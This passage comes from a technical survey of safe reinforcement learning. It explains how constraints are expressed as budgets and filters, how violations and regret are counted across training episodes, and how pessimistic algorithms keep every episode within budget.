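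Discounting makes the approximation much more demanding. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, want the agent to stay in a safe set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. They replace this requirement with a limit on discounted time outside the set, which guarantees safety up to a chosen time T. The result requires a policy that stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − γᵀ(1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99, T = 600 and δ = 0.05, that policy may leave the set in only about one run in 830,000. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, a policy that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode would be enough.

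### Limits on a single episode's total

To protect the drone's battery, the engineer has to limit the total in each flight. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the strictest form of this requirement, in which the total must stay within the limit with probability 1, even during training. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a looser form, in which the total may exceed a threshold η with probability at most ε.

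Both requirements need the accumulated cost in the state, as in the example of the rough and smooth ground. This cost, z, starts at 0 and follows

z_{h+1} = z_h + c_h(s_h,a_h)

A terminal cost of 1 if the final z exceeds η, with a budget of ε, then expresses the second requirement exactly. Setting ε = 0 gives the first requirement.

The accumulated cost also makes it possible to limit the worst outcomes. The *conditional value at risk* at level α is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. For the two policies above and α = 0.05, it is 1 for policy A and 20 for policy B. If C is an episode's total cost, this average is at most d exactly when there is some number t for which

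E[max(C − t, 0)] ≤ α(d − t)

For a fixed t, this is an ordinary budget on a terminal cost, the amount by which the final z exceeds t. The engineer can solve the problem for a range of values of t and keep the solution with the highest return. With d = 5, policy A satisfies the constraint at t = 1, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.2, but policy B violates it for every t.

Wachi and colleagues mention limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance, but these do not reduce to a budget in this way. A policy that always earns 0 and a policy that always earns 10 both have zero variance, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives a variance of 25. A mixture of two policies that satisfy a variance limit can therefore violate it, whereas averaging the occupancy measures of policies that meet a budget always gives an occupancy measure that also meets it.

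### A limit for every place or condition

Some safety requirements consist of infinitely many constraints. In *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) consider a ship whose expected pollution must stay below a threshold u_x at every place x in a region. A single budget for the whole region would let the ship concentrate its pollution in one place. Their model has a cost function c_y and a threshold u_y for every y in a compact set, where y can represent a place, a time or an unknown condition. Requiring the expected cost to stay below d from every starting state has a similar form.

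An engineer can approximate the continuum with a grid if the costs and thresholds vary smoothly. Suppose the gap between expected pollution and its threshold changes by at most 0.1 per kilometre. On a grid with points one kilometre apart, every place is within about 0.71 kilometres of a grid point, so tightening each threshold by 0.071 protects the places in between. A sea of 100 by 100 kilometres would still need about 10,000 budgets.

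Zhang and colleagues consider a plain grid very inefficient because it doesn't use the smoothness. One of their algorithms for finite states and actions starts with a single constraint and solves the resulting linear programme. It then searches for the point where the solution breaks its limit by the most, adds the constraint at that point, and repeats until no violation exceeds a tolerance. A second algorithm trains neural networks and can handle continuous states.

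| Requirement | Cost to charge | Budget | Addition to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most d | c_h | d | none |
| Expected cost at most τ at every step | c_h at one step only, for each step | τ for each step | none |
| Cost never above τ at any step | 1 for each step above τ | 0 | none |
| Chance of any unsafe step at most δ | 1 for the first unsafe step | δ | flag |
| Chance that the total exceeds η at most ε | 1 at the end if the total exceeds η | ε | accumulated cost |
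| Total never above d | 1 at the end if the total exceeds d | 0 | accumulated cost |
| Average of the worst share α at most d | excess of the total over t, at the end | α(d − t) for some t | accumulated cost |
| Expected total at most u_y for every y | c_y for each y | u_y for each y | none |

### When the budget is zero

Two rows of the table have a budget of 0, which makes sense for requirements that must never fail. But if such a requirement means staying in a bounded set, no policy can meet it under Gaussian noise, as with the cart.

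The chance of a violation may be tiny at each step, but it accumulates. A controller that aims for the middle of a track at every step, with the edges five standard deviations away on either side, leaves the track with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step, or about once in 2,900 episodes of 600 steps. Over 10,000 episodes, the probability that it leaves at least once is about 97%. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe throughout an endless run is zero.

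These figures come from the tails of the Gaussian formula, which engineers can rarely check against data. A motor has limited power and a gust of wind has limited strength, so a model with bounded noise may be more realistic. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes uncertainty by a set of possible next states and ignores their probabilities, because strict safety requires even the unlikely ones to be safe. The guarantee then holds only if the true next state is always in the set.

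If costs are never negative, a zero budget also leaves no policy with a positive safety margin, because the margin is the budget d minus the policy's expected cost. Two results that need such a policy therefore don't apply. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* assumes a known policy with margin ξ > 0, and its bound on lost return divides by ξ. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses a strictly feasible policy to find an upper limit for the multiplier.

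The results formally apply when the budget d is positive but very small, though they may be of little use. The earlier bound on the multiplier is the gap in return divided by the margin ξ. Since ξ can't exceed d, the bound is at least the gap divided by d. For a gap of 1 and a budget of 0.0001, the bound is at least 10,000.

Algorithms designed for step-wise limits avoid this problem by measuring the margin in the units of the original cost. If the limit is a speed of 10 and a known safe action keeps the speed at 6, the margin is 4. Replacing the original cost with a cost of 1 for each step above the limit leaves the feasible policies unchanged, but the learner can no longer tell from the cost how close an action comes to the limit.

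Shi and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a set of safe transitions whose safety values it knows. They also assume that it knows which next states are possible after each action, though not how probable they are. This knowledge does not help with Gaussian noise, because every next state is then possible. They also avoid a common model in which the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, because no algorithm could then keep away from the unsafe states.

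### Writing and observing the cost

A budget requires somebody to turn harm into numbers. The race car's cost adds collision energy to the number of steps outside the arena, which fixes how the two trade off. A car could therefore make up for a harder collision by spending less time outside. Separate budgets would remove this tradeoff, but the engineer would then have to choose two limits.

Zhang and colleagues point out that hand-written cost functions may be wrong, and propose using one constraint for each version that the engineer thinks possible. In their example, an underwater drone must stay within its battery capacity for every combination of salinity, temperature and current that it might meet. This protects against errors within the chosen range, but not against a harm that every version leaves out. Each constraint also limits only the expected energy use, so a single trip could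 exceed the battery's capacity even in a known current.

The task is easier if the limits concern measured physical quantities. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, list temperature and pressure in a data centre, angles and torques in a robot, and a vehicle's distance from obstacles as examples. Engineers often know these limits already. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls a constraint *explicit* if it has a formula that a program can check. For an *implicit* constraint, the agent must learn a function that predicts whether a state and action are acceptable.

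The learner may also see the cost only through noisy measurements, a case that Shi, Zuo and their colleagues allow for. The noise affects the criteria differently. If each cost reading has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the error in the measured total over 600 steps has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Averaging over many episodes reduces this error, so the engineer can still estimate the expected cost. But an agent that has to keep each episode's total below a limit needs an accurate running total during the episode, and averaging afterwards does not help it. A flag has a similar weakness, because a sensor that misses the first unsafe step leaves the flag at 1.

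If the state is hidden, a budget on expected cost still has a clear meaning, and an inspector who records the costs can check it without knowing what the agent could see. Finding the best policy becomes harder, though, because the agent may need to remember past observations. By contrast, enforcing a rule that the car must stay clear of the tyres at every step requires a reliable estimate of the car's position at every step. If that estimate can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the controller has to keep the car an extra 5 centimetres from each tyre.

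### Control methods that enforce state constraints

Control engineers often start from a set of permitted states and design a controller that keeps the system inside it. In model predictive control, the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, and each plan must keep future states within the limits. A control barrier function assigns a number to each state, and the controller chooses only actions that keep this number on the safe side of a threshold. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* notes that these methods rely on prior knowledge of the system's dynamics.

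A *safety filter* adds such protection to a learning agent. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that measures the risk, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for replacing or changing the agent's action.

Dalal and colleagues built a simple version for continuous actions. They train a neural network g to predict how an action changes a measured safety signal m:

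m(s′) ≈ m(s) + g(s)·a

If the agent's intended action a₀ would push the signal above its limit M, the filter makes the smallest change that prevents this:

a = a₀ − λg(s), where λ = max(0, (m(s) + g(s)·a₀ − M) / (g(s)·g(s)))

For the cart, the signal is its position, g is 1, and a sensible limit is M = 0.836. The filter shortens a first move of 1 to 0.836, which is also the best first move under the budget of 0.05. Without a terminal cost, the budget then allows the cart to drive off the track on its second move. The filter checks the next state, so it restricts the last move too. But if a slip has already carried the cart past 0.836, the formula gives a backward move, which the cart cannot make. Dalal and colleagues assume that an allowed correction exists and that at most one limit matters at a time.

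They developed the filter because they thought constraints that hold only in expectation were unsuitable for systems that must be safe in every state they visit. They report no violations while the agent learned in their simulated tasks. That count excludes the 1,000 episodes per task in which the agent took random actions to collect data for the network. Those episodes ended early if the agent broke a constraint. The method also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that actions take effect quickly, and it keeps a margin from the true limits to allow for momentum.

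Yang and colleagues try to learn the dynamics without violating any constraint. They define a *feasible zone* as a set of states and actions that satisfies the constraints and that the system cannot leave, whichever possible next state occurs. The agent starts with a rough model and the small zone that is safe under it. Data from inside the zone make the model more accurate, which lets the agent identify more safe actions, and the zone grows until new data no longer enlarge it. Their algorithm violated no constraints in tests on classic control tasks. The theory guarantees safety for an unlimited time when the dynamics are deterministic and vary smoothly.

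This guarantee is much stronger than a budget on expected cost, and for a robot working near people it may be the only acceptable kind. It also requires different prior knowledge. Yang and colleagues need a model whose sets of possible next states always contain the true next state, while a learner with a budget typically needs a baseline policy with a safety margin. A cautious policy may be easier to obtain than a model with trustworthy error bounds, especially for a system with many parts. However, a feasible zone does not limit harm that builds up, such as battery use, while each state is acceptable, unless the state includes the accumulated amount.

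Filters can also interfere with learning. When a filter replaces an action with its fallback, the result no longer depends on what the agent intended, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Cao and colleagues instead blend the agent's action with the fallback action:

executed action = (1 − w) × agent's action + w × fallback action

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If w is 0.8, the variance of the agent's random exploration falls to 4 per cent of its original value. In simulated tests, the blend was as safe as standard filters, and learning was more stable. The formula for w assumes that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions.

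An engineer can use a filter to prevent collisions and a budget to limit energy use and wear. The filter then becomes part of the transition kernel, and the budgeted model applies to the filtered system. The learner still has to explore that system without exceeding the budget.

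## How are safety and performance counted over many episodes?

A budget determines whether a single policy is acceptable, but an online learner may use a different policy in each of its K episodes. Any guarantee about the learner therefore needs a rule for adding up costs and returns across episodes. Under some rules, a learner can exceed the budget in half of its episodes and still have a total violation of zero.

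### The online protocol

Every episode k follows the same steps:

1. The agent chooses a policy π_k using only data from earlier episodes.
2. It starts from a state drawn from μ and follows π_k for H steps.
3. At each step it observes the state and the reward and cost of its action.
4. The system goes back to a fresh start, and the agent adds the new data to its record.

Under *bandit feedback*, the agent sees the reward and cost only of the actions it takes. For example, a car that passes a tyre on the left gets no information about the cost of passing on the right. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) also covers the case where the agent sees the whole reward and cost functions.

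In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), the agent starts out knowing the states, the actions, the horizon, the budget, a baseline policy and an upper limit on that policy's expected cost. It has to learn the transition kernel and the average costs. For continuous problems, Wendl and colleagues assume that the agent knows how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can vary, but not the equation of motion.

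The budget limits the expected cost of π_k, which the agent never observes directly. In each episode, the agent observes one total cost. If the cart's policy passes the edge with probability 0.1, twice its budget of 0.05, nine episodes in ten still have zero cost. The measures below use the true expected values, so they are tools for proofs and simulations, and an agent cannot calculate them from its own record.

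### Regret

Let J_r(π) be the expected return of a policy, J_c(π) its expected total cost, and π* the best feasible policy. The *cumulative regret* is the return lost over all K episodes compared with always running π*:

regret(K) = Σ_k [J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)]

If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode goes to zero. A regret of 50√K, for example, means an average loss of 5 over 100 episodes and 0.5 over 10,000.

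*Simple regret* is the shortfall of the final policy alone. Suppose the best feasible return is 10, and a learner explores a track for 9,000 episodes with a return of 0 in each, then drives perfectly for another 1,000. Its simple regret is 0, but its cumulative regret is 90,000. Such a long period without reward may be acceptable on a test track, but not for a delivery robot that has to work while it learns. Wendl and colleagues criticize ActSafe for this reason. ActSafe is an earlier safe method that explores without regard to reward and guarantees only a low simple regret.

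With a budget, regret can also be negative, because an infeasible policy may collect more reward than π*. A stricter version therefore counts only the shortfalls, max(0, J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)). If every π_k is feasible, none collects more reward than π*, so the two versions are equal.

### Three ways to count violations

There are three common standards for the costs:

signed sum = Σ_k [J_c(π_k) − d]

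positive excess = Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

no excess: J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k

Suppose the budget is 10 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 20 from one episode to the next. The signed sum of the differences from the budget is zero after every second episode. The sum of only the positive differences grows by 10 every second episode and reaches 5,000 after 1,000 episodes. If no episode may exceed the budget, the learner fails the first time it uses the policy with expected cost 20.

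*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls this offsetting "error cancellation". It can also affect returns. If the low-cost policy earns 4, the high-cost one earns 16 and the best feasible policy earns 10, the signed regret is also zero. The learner then looks perfect on both measures, although it never uses the best feasible policy.

The table compares four invented learners over 10,000 episodes with a budget of 10.

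| Expected cost in episode k | Signed sum | Positive excess | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 in turn | 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 for the first 100 episodes, then 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 + 10/√k | about 1,985 | about 1,985 | 10,000 |
| always 9 | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |

A learner can have a low positive excess and still exceed the budget in every episode. The learner with cost 10 + 10/√k does this, though by less than 1 after the hundredth episode. A low positive excess does limit the number of large violations. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a positive excess of V allows at most V/ε episodes that are over budget by ε or more. An engineer who wants to limit violations of any size can give the learner a slightly lower budget, d − ε. If the positive excess over this lower budget is V, at most V/ε episodes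 exceed d, because each of them exceeds the lower budget by more than ε.

The signed sum suits problems such as limiting a company's electricity bill, where cheap days offset expensive ones. A signed sum of zero or less also means that an agent that picks one of the K policies at random for each new episode stays within the budget on average. But *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives power grids and automated anaesthesia as cases where safe episodes do not make up for harmful ones.

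### Why early primal-dual bounds used the signed sum

In a primal-dual method with step size η, the multiplier after episode k is never less than λ_k + η(J_c(π_k) − d). If λ starts at zero, adding up these inequalities over K episodes gives

Σ_k [J_c(π_k) − d] ≤ λ_{K+1} / η

The multiplier therefore accumulates the signed excesses. If it always stays below Λ, and η is 1/√K, the signed sum is at most Λ√K. This argument gives no information about individual episodes. The published proofs are longer because they also handle estimation errors and, usually, a cap on the multiplier.

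For the cart with its edge at 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, the signed sum can stay small while the positive excess keeps growing. With η = 0.1, the cart's multiplier never rises above about 0.75, so the signed sum never exceeds about 7.5, however many episodes it runs. But the cart makes a full move in about 46 per cent of episodes and exceeds the budget by about 0.5 each time, so its positive excess after 10,000 episodes is about 2,300.

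Efroni and colleagues analysed both kinds of method for finite problems. Two of their algorithms solve a linear programme in each episode to find the best policy over all the models consistent with the data. The policy meets the budget in the model it was planned for, so its true excess is at most the error in that model, which shrinks as data accumulate. These algorithms have a positive excess of order √K. For their two algorithms based on multipliers, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum, also at order √K, and they left open whether a stronger result was possible.

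The question mattered because linear programmes are slow in large problems, and many practical implementations use multipliers instead. Ding and colleagues proved a √K bound on the signed sum for problems that may have infinitely many states, provided that the kernels, rewards and costs are linear in known features. Their constraint limits the average over all episodes, so it allows cancellation by definition. The violation bound in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026), which is of order K^(3/4), still lets episodes below the cost limit offset those above it.

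### Bounds on the positive excess

Müller and colleagues were the first to prove that, in finite problems, an efficient primal-dual method can make both the positive excess and the strict version of regret grow sublinearly. Both are at most of order K^0.93 over K episodes. The method regularises the policy and the multiplier to damp their swings, and it estimates rewards and constraints optimistically so that the agent explores.

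The exponent, exactly 13/14, comes from a trade-off in choosing the regularisation strength τ and the cap λ_max on the multiplier. The bound on each episode's excess includes one term proportional to τλ_max and another proportional to 1/λ_max, so raising the cap shrinks the second term but enlarges the first. A smaller τ would shrink the first term but slow convergence. The best compromise in the proof gives a bound of order K^(−1/14) on the average excess over K episodes, so reducing that bound tenfold takes 10¹⁴ times as many episodes.

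The theorem therefore guarantees that large violations eventually become rare, but it guarantees little for any realistic number of episodes. Müller and colleagues consider their theoretical settings overly pessimistic, so they chose settings by experiment when they tested the algorithm on random problems with five states, five actions and five steps. Its oscillations died down, while those of the standard method continued. Changing the standard method's step size changed the speed of its oscillations but did not make them smaller. However, the standard method did better on the signed counts.

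*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced both bounds to order √K. Its algorithm sets the multiplier to (H + 1)/ξ_max if an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is over budget and to 0 otherwise, instead of adjusting it gradually. A policy optimiser designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes then updates the policy.

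The main idea of the proof is easiest to see if we pretend that the agent knows the expected costs. Let a policy's score in episode k be its return minus λ_k times the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget. With rewards between 0 and 1, a multiplier of H/ξ_max is already high enough that no policy gains by exceeding the budget. The additional 1/ξ_max is then a pure loss, so

score of π_k ≤ J_r(π*) − (positive excess in episode k) / ξ_max

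The best feasible policy scores at least J_r(π*) in every episode. The optimiser guarantees that the learner's total score falls short of that policy's total by at most order √K/ξ_max. The total positive excess divided by ξ_max can't be larger than this shortfall, so the excess is at most order √K. The learner can't score above J_r(π*) in any episode, so good episodes can't offset bad ones. When the learner has to estimate the costs and the kernel, the proof has extra error terms, which also add up to order √K.

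The algorithm needs ξ_max as an input. The argument could use a smaller known margin instead, but this would make the multiplier larger and the regret bound weaker. The constants are also large. For a problem with 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, the bound on violation falls below the largest possible violation only after about 10¹¹ episodes, even without logarithmic factors. The √K rate describes how violation grows in the long run and is not suitable for predicting the damage in a particular project.

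Zuo, Wang and He instead tighten the budget by a margin that shrinks as the agent learns. Their positive excess stays almost constant, but their regret bound is of order K^(5/6), so the extra safety may reduce return. The table shows how much each bound grows when the number of episodes increases a hundredfold, ignoring logarithms.

| Algorithm | How it counts violation | Growth of the regret bound | Growth of the violation bound |
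|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programmes | positive excess | 10 times | 10 times |
| Efroni and colleagues, multipliers | signed sum | 10 times | 10 times |
| Müller and colleagues | positive excess | 72 times | 72 times |
| Stradi and colleagues | positive excess | 10 times | 10 times |
| Zuo, Wang and He | positive excess | 46 times | none |

A low total does not guarantee a good final policy, since the last episode could be one of the rare bad ones. The methods of Müller and colleagues and of Zuo, Wang and He also bound the final policy's error, but Stradi and colleagues' method does not. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the guarantee that matters for a robot, because its owner will run a single policy after training. For finite problems, they reduce the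 number of episodes needed for an error of ε from order ε⁻¹⁴ to order ε⁻⁶. They also extend the result to large state spaces with suitable features, where the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features instead of states.

### What "with high probability" covers

None of these bounds on positive excess rules out violations early in training, because the learners have no baseline policy to start from. Given a baseline policy with a safety margin, some algorithms can meet the no-excess standard, but only "with high probability". Zuo and Stradi define this as a single event on which every episode is feasible:

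P( J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ

A single guarantee covering all episodes is much stronger than a separate guarantee for each one. If each of 1,000 episodes independently had a 1 per cent chance of using an infeasible policy, we would expect about ten to use one, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. With a single guarantee and δ = 0.01, the chance that none does is at least 99 per cent.

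The event is usually that the confidence set contains the true model throughout training. In the continuous problem of Wendl and colleagues, for instance, the true dynamics must lie within the model's error bounds at every state and action after every episode. As long as this holds, the rule for choosing policies guarantees that each one stays within the budget.

Making the error bounds hold for all episodes at once widens them only slightly. In the analysis by Stradi and colleagues, the width of the bound on an average cost is proportional to √ln(K|S||A|/δ), where K is the number of episodes and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.01, the bounds for 10,000 episodes are about a third wider than those for one episode.

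If the event fails, however, the agent may exceed the budget in many episodes. For example, if unlucky early data make a slippery corner look dry, the agent may take it too fast in one episode after another until new data correct the model. If engineers trained 100 separate learners with δ = 0.01, they should expect about 99 or more to stay within the budget throughout, but the guarantee doesn't limit how often the others exceed it.

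The probability δ is also calculated assuming that the model's premises are true. If the real noise differs from the assumed kind, or the baseline is less safe than the engineer believes, the true chance of failure may be much higher.

### What a reset supplies

All these measures assume that each episode starts with a reset. Resets make the policies comparable, because J_r and J_c are averages over starts drawn from μ. They also limit how long a mistake can affect the agent. Suppose an agent faces two identical gates, one leading to the goal and the other to an inescapable pit. With resets, an agent that chooses the pit loses one episode and takes the other gate in the next. Without resets, it loses all future reward, and no learning algorithm can avoid that risk without information about the gates.

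*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, notes that resets are easy enough in a laboratory, but that many real systems cannot be reset safely, and that resetting a system in production can cause costly disruption. A power grid, for example, can't be switched off after each attempt to control it. Some methods need resets even more often than the episodic model assumes. According to Wendl and colleagues, one earlier method with guarantees for continuous problems relies on manual resets at every time step.

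The episodic model also ignores any effort or risk involved in the reset, even when a person has to do it. If a robot drives itself back, the engineer can include the return trip in the episode so that its costs count towards the budget. The robot must then reach the starting area by step H, and a breakdown on the way still needs outside help.

### Learning from a single unbroken run

Without resets, an agent that has just updated its policy can estimate the policy's future reward and cost only from its current state s_k, whereas the original problem concerns reward and cost from the initial state s₀. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues study when a primal-dual method can still use these estimates. Their algorithm runs the system for a random number of steps, estimates the values from the state it has reached, and updates the policy and the multiplier without returning to s₀.

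An update computed from s_k provably still improves the objective for s₀ if the policy visits similar states from both starting points. The closer the policy is to the best one, the more closely the two distributions of visited states must agree, because the possible improvement is smaller. A rough match is enough when the policy is far from the best one, since the direction of improvement is then clear.

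This agreement is likely if the effect of the starting state fades quickly and the discount factor is close to 1. The theory therefore assumes that the system is *ergodic* under every policy the agent may use, meaning that the long-run distribution of states does not depend on where the system started. A building with a thermostat plausibly satisfies this, since yesterday's temperature soon stops mattering. The assumption excludes systems that can be permanently damaged, such as a car that can overturn, though preventing such damage is often the main reason for wanting safety.

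The result is also weaker than a regret bound. It shows that the updates point in a useful direction but does not limit the reward lost or the cost incurred during learning. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task with obstacles, where they tried to keep the agent safe as it learned, by approaching the best policy from the cautious side. They left a guarantee of this safety to future work.

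*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* guarantees safety throughout a continuing task, with high probability. According to Efroni and colleagues, though, the agent must already know the transition probabilities and have a safe initial policy, and the system must be ergodic. They consider these requirements too strong for the approach to be practical. Müller and colleagues list continuing tasks judged by average reward as an open problem for their own algorithm.

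In an unbroken run, the natural replacement for a budget of d per episode is a limit of d/H on the long-run average cost per step. An agent can meet that limit with a long cautious period followed by a long dangerous one, so low costs in one period can offset high costs in another even if the agent never changes its policy. A limit at every step would prevent this.

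## How can a learner stay within the budget in every episode?

The strictest standard requires every policy from π₁ to π_K to have an expected cost of at most d. Algorithms that meet it start from a policy that the engineer already knows is safe. They try a new policy only when its expected cost would be at most d even if the uncertain parts of the model turned out to be unfavourable.

### Why the first episode needs prior knowledge

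Suppose an episode has a single step in which the agent must press one of two buttons. One has cost 1, the other has cost 0, and the budget is 0.25. Before its first episode, the agent cannot tell the buttons apart. Any policy presses one of them with probability at least one half, and if that button has cost 1, the expected cost is at least 0.5. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its first policy is feasible, because it has no data yet on which button has cost 1.

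The difficulty persists beyond the first episode. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite a proof that even in one-step problems, no algorithm without further information can guarantee both feasible policies in every episode and regret that grows more slowly than K. The usual remedy is to give the agent a baseline policy and its expected cost. Stradi and colleagues consider this realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

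In the button example, suppose the baseline is to press neither button, which has no cost. The agent could then press one button with probability 0.25 and otherwise press neither. Its expected cost would be at most 0.25 whichever button it picked, and it would probably find out within a few episodes which one is costly. This works only because the baseline has a safety margin. If pressing neither button cost 0.25, the baseline would still be feasible but would use up the whole budget, so any chance of pressing the costly button would push the expected cost over it.

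A learner that must meet a limit at every step needs similar knowledge. According to Shi and colleagues, an engineer can get the learner's initial safe transitions from existing strategies or from trials that earn little reward. The learner also needs an accurate list of the possible next states for each action. If the list wrongly includes an unsafe state, the learner never tries that action and may lose reward in every episode. If the list omits an unsafe state that the action can lead to, the learner may end up there.

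### Learning how far the cart can move

Prior knowledge can also be a bound on an unknown quantity. In the cart example with the edge at 1, random slips of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, suppose the track may also slope. A move of a from position s then takes the cart to s + a + θ, plus the slip. The engineer knows that the shift θ is between −0.2 and 0.2. Its true value is zero, but the agent does not know this.

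In the first episode, the agent has to allow for a shift of 0.2 towards the edge. Without a shift, its longest first move within the budget was 0.836, so the longest move it can be sure is within the budget is 0.636. It then compares where the cart landed with where the agent aimed. The difference is a measurement of θ whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1. After n episodes, the 95 per cent interval around the average of the n measurements extends 0.196/√n to either side. The table assumes that the estimate is exactly zero each time.

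| Episodes completed | Half-width of the interval | Longest first move judged safe | Real probability of passing the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.636 | 0.0001 |
| 25 | 0.039 | 0.796 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.816 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.834 | 0.048 |

The cart's reward is the distance it chooses to move, so the return lost in each episode equals the half-width. These losses add up to about 3.8 over 100 episodes and about 39 over 10,000. The total grows only about tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold, because the sum of 1/√n over K episodes grows like 2√K.

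Each of these intervals contains θ with probability 95 per cent, but this applies to each episode separately. In 2.5 per cent of cases the interval lies wholly below θ and the agent moves too far, so we should expect two or three infeasible policies in 100 episodes. To keep all 100 within the budget with probability 95 per cent, the agent can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of failure equally among them. Each interval may then fail to contain θ only once in 2,000 times, which makes it about 1.8 times as wide. The move after 25 episodes falls to 0.766, and the loss over 100 episodes rises to about 6.4.

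The agent controlling the cart also has an advantage that most learners lack: every move is equally informative, because the shift affects short and long moves alike. Suppose instead that θ affected only moves longer than 0.7, where the wheels begin to lose their grip. The agent could safely move 0.7 but would learn nothing about θ, and any longer move might exceed the budget. If it ran only single moves that it could prove safe, it would move 0.7 in every episode and lose 0.136 each time.

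### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

In a general finite problem, the agent has to estimate the whole transition kernel as well as the rewards and costs. According to Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, the first algorithm to combine slowly growing regret with no violations in this setting was OptPess-LP. It comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Let N be the number of states and M the number of actions, and let rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Before every episode, OptPess-LP does the following:

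1. It estimates the transition probabilities, average reward and average cost of each state-action pair from its n visits so far. Each estimate gets an error bar β = √(Z/n), where Z = ln(16N²MHK/δ).
2. It raises the estimated cost of each pair by (1 + HN)β.
3. It raises the estimated reward of each pair by a larger multiple of β.
4. It computes the baseline's expected cost with the raised costs. If the result is d − ξ/2 or more, it runs the baseline.
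5. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest raised return among those whose raised cost is at most d. A linear programme finds this policy.

The models within the error bars form the confidence set. The increase in cost has two parts because the estimates can be wrong in two ways. The first part, β, covers an error in the cost itself. Yu and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the real kernel may lead to high-cost states more often than the estimated one does. Each of the N next-state probabilities can be off by β, and landing in a worse state can add up to H to the cost of the episode, so the second part is HNβ. If all the error bars hold, a policy's real expected cost is at most its raised cost, so every policy that passes step 5 is feasible.

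Pessimism alone would make the agent avoid actions it has rarely tried. Increasing the reward in step 3 counteracts this by encouraging the agent to try unfamiliar actions, as long as their raised cost still fits the budget. When the agent tries one, either it earns a high return or the error bars for that action shrink, which gives the agent less reason to choose it again.

The agent needs step 4 because the error bars in the early episodes are so wide that no policy passes the test, not even the baseline, which the agent already knows is safe. Running the baseline collects data about the states it visits, so the baseline's raised cost falls. Once that cost is clearly below the budget, policies close to the baseline also pass, and the agent can start to improve. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* analyses the same rule in one-step problems with linear rewards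 and utilities, and shows that the agent has to run the baseline for this purpose in at most about ln(K)/ξ² episodes, up to constants that depend on the problem.

In larger problems those constants can be enormous. One example has 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, a margin of 5, a billion episodes and δ = 0.01. After 10,000 visits to a pair, its error bar β is about 0.065, and the algorithm raises the pair's cost by about 65, although no real cost exceeds 1. Even a baseline that visited the same ten states in every episode would need roughly 700 million episodes to pass the test in step 4.

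Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) saw this behaviour in small simulations in *DOPE*. In one, a wireless station sends media to a device whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. The station should keep the buffer from running empty, but it may use its fast service in only 5 of 10 steps on average. The baseline was the policy that would be best if the budget were a fifth as large. OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget, but it kept to the baseline for a long time. As a result, its regret was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes when the regret of their own algorithm, DOPE, had begun to level off.

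DOPE uses narrower error bars that account for the variance of each transition. With the same numbers of states, actions and steps, but 10,000 episodes in the formula, a next state with an estimated probability of 0.01 has an error bar of about 0.02 after 10,000 visits, compared with 0.055 in OptPess-LP. DOPE further encourages exploration by planning with the kernel in the confidence set that allows the highest expected reward. This does not increase the risk of exceeding the budget, because the increase in cost is large enough to allow for the difference between the chosen kernel and the real one.

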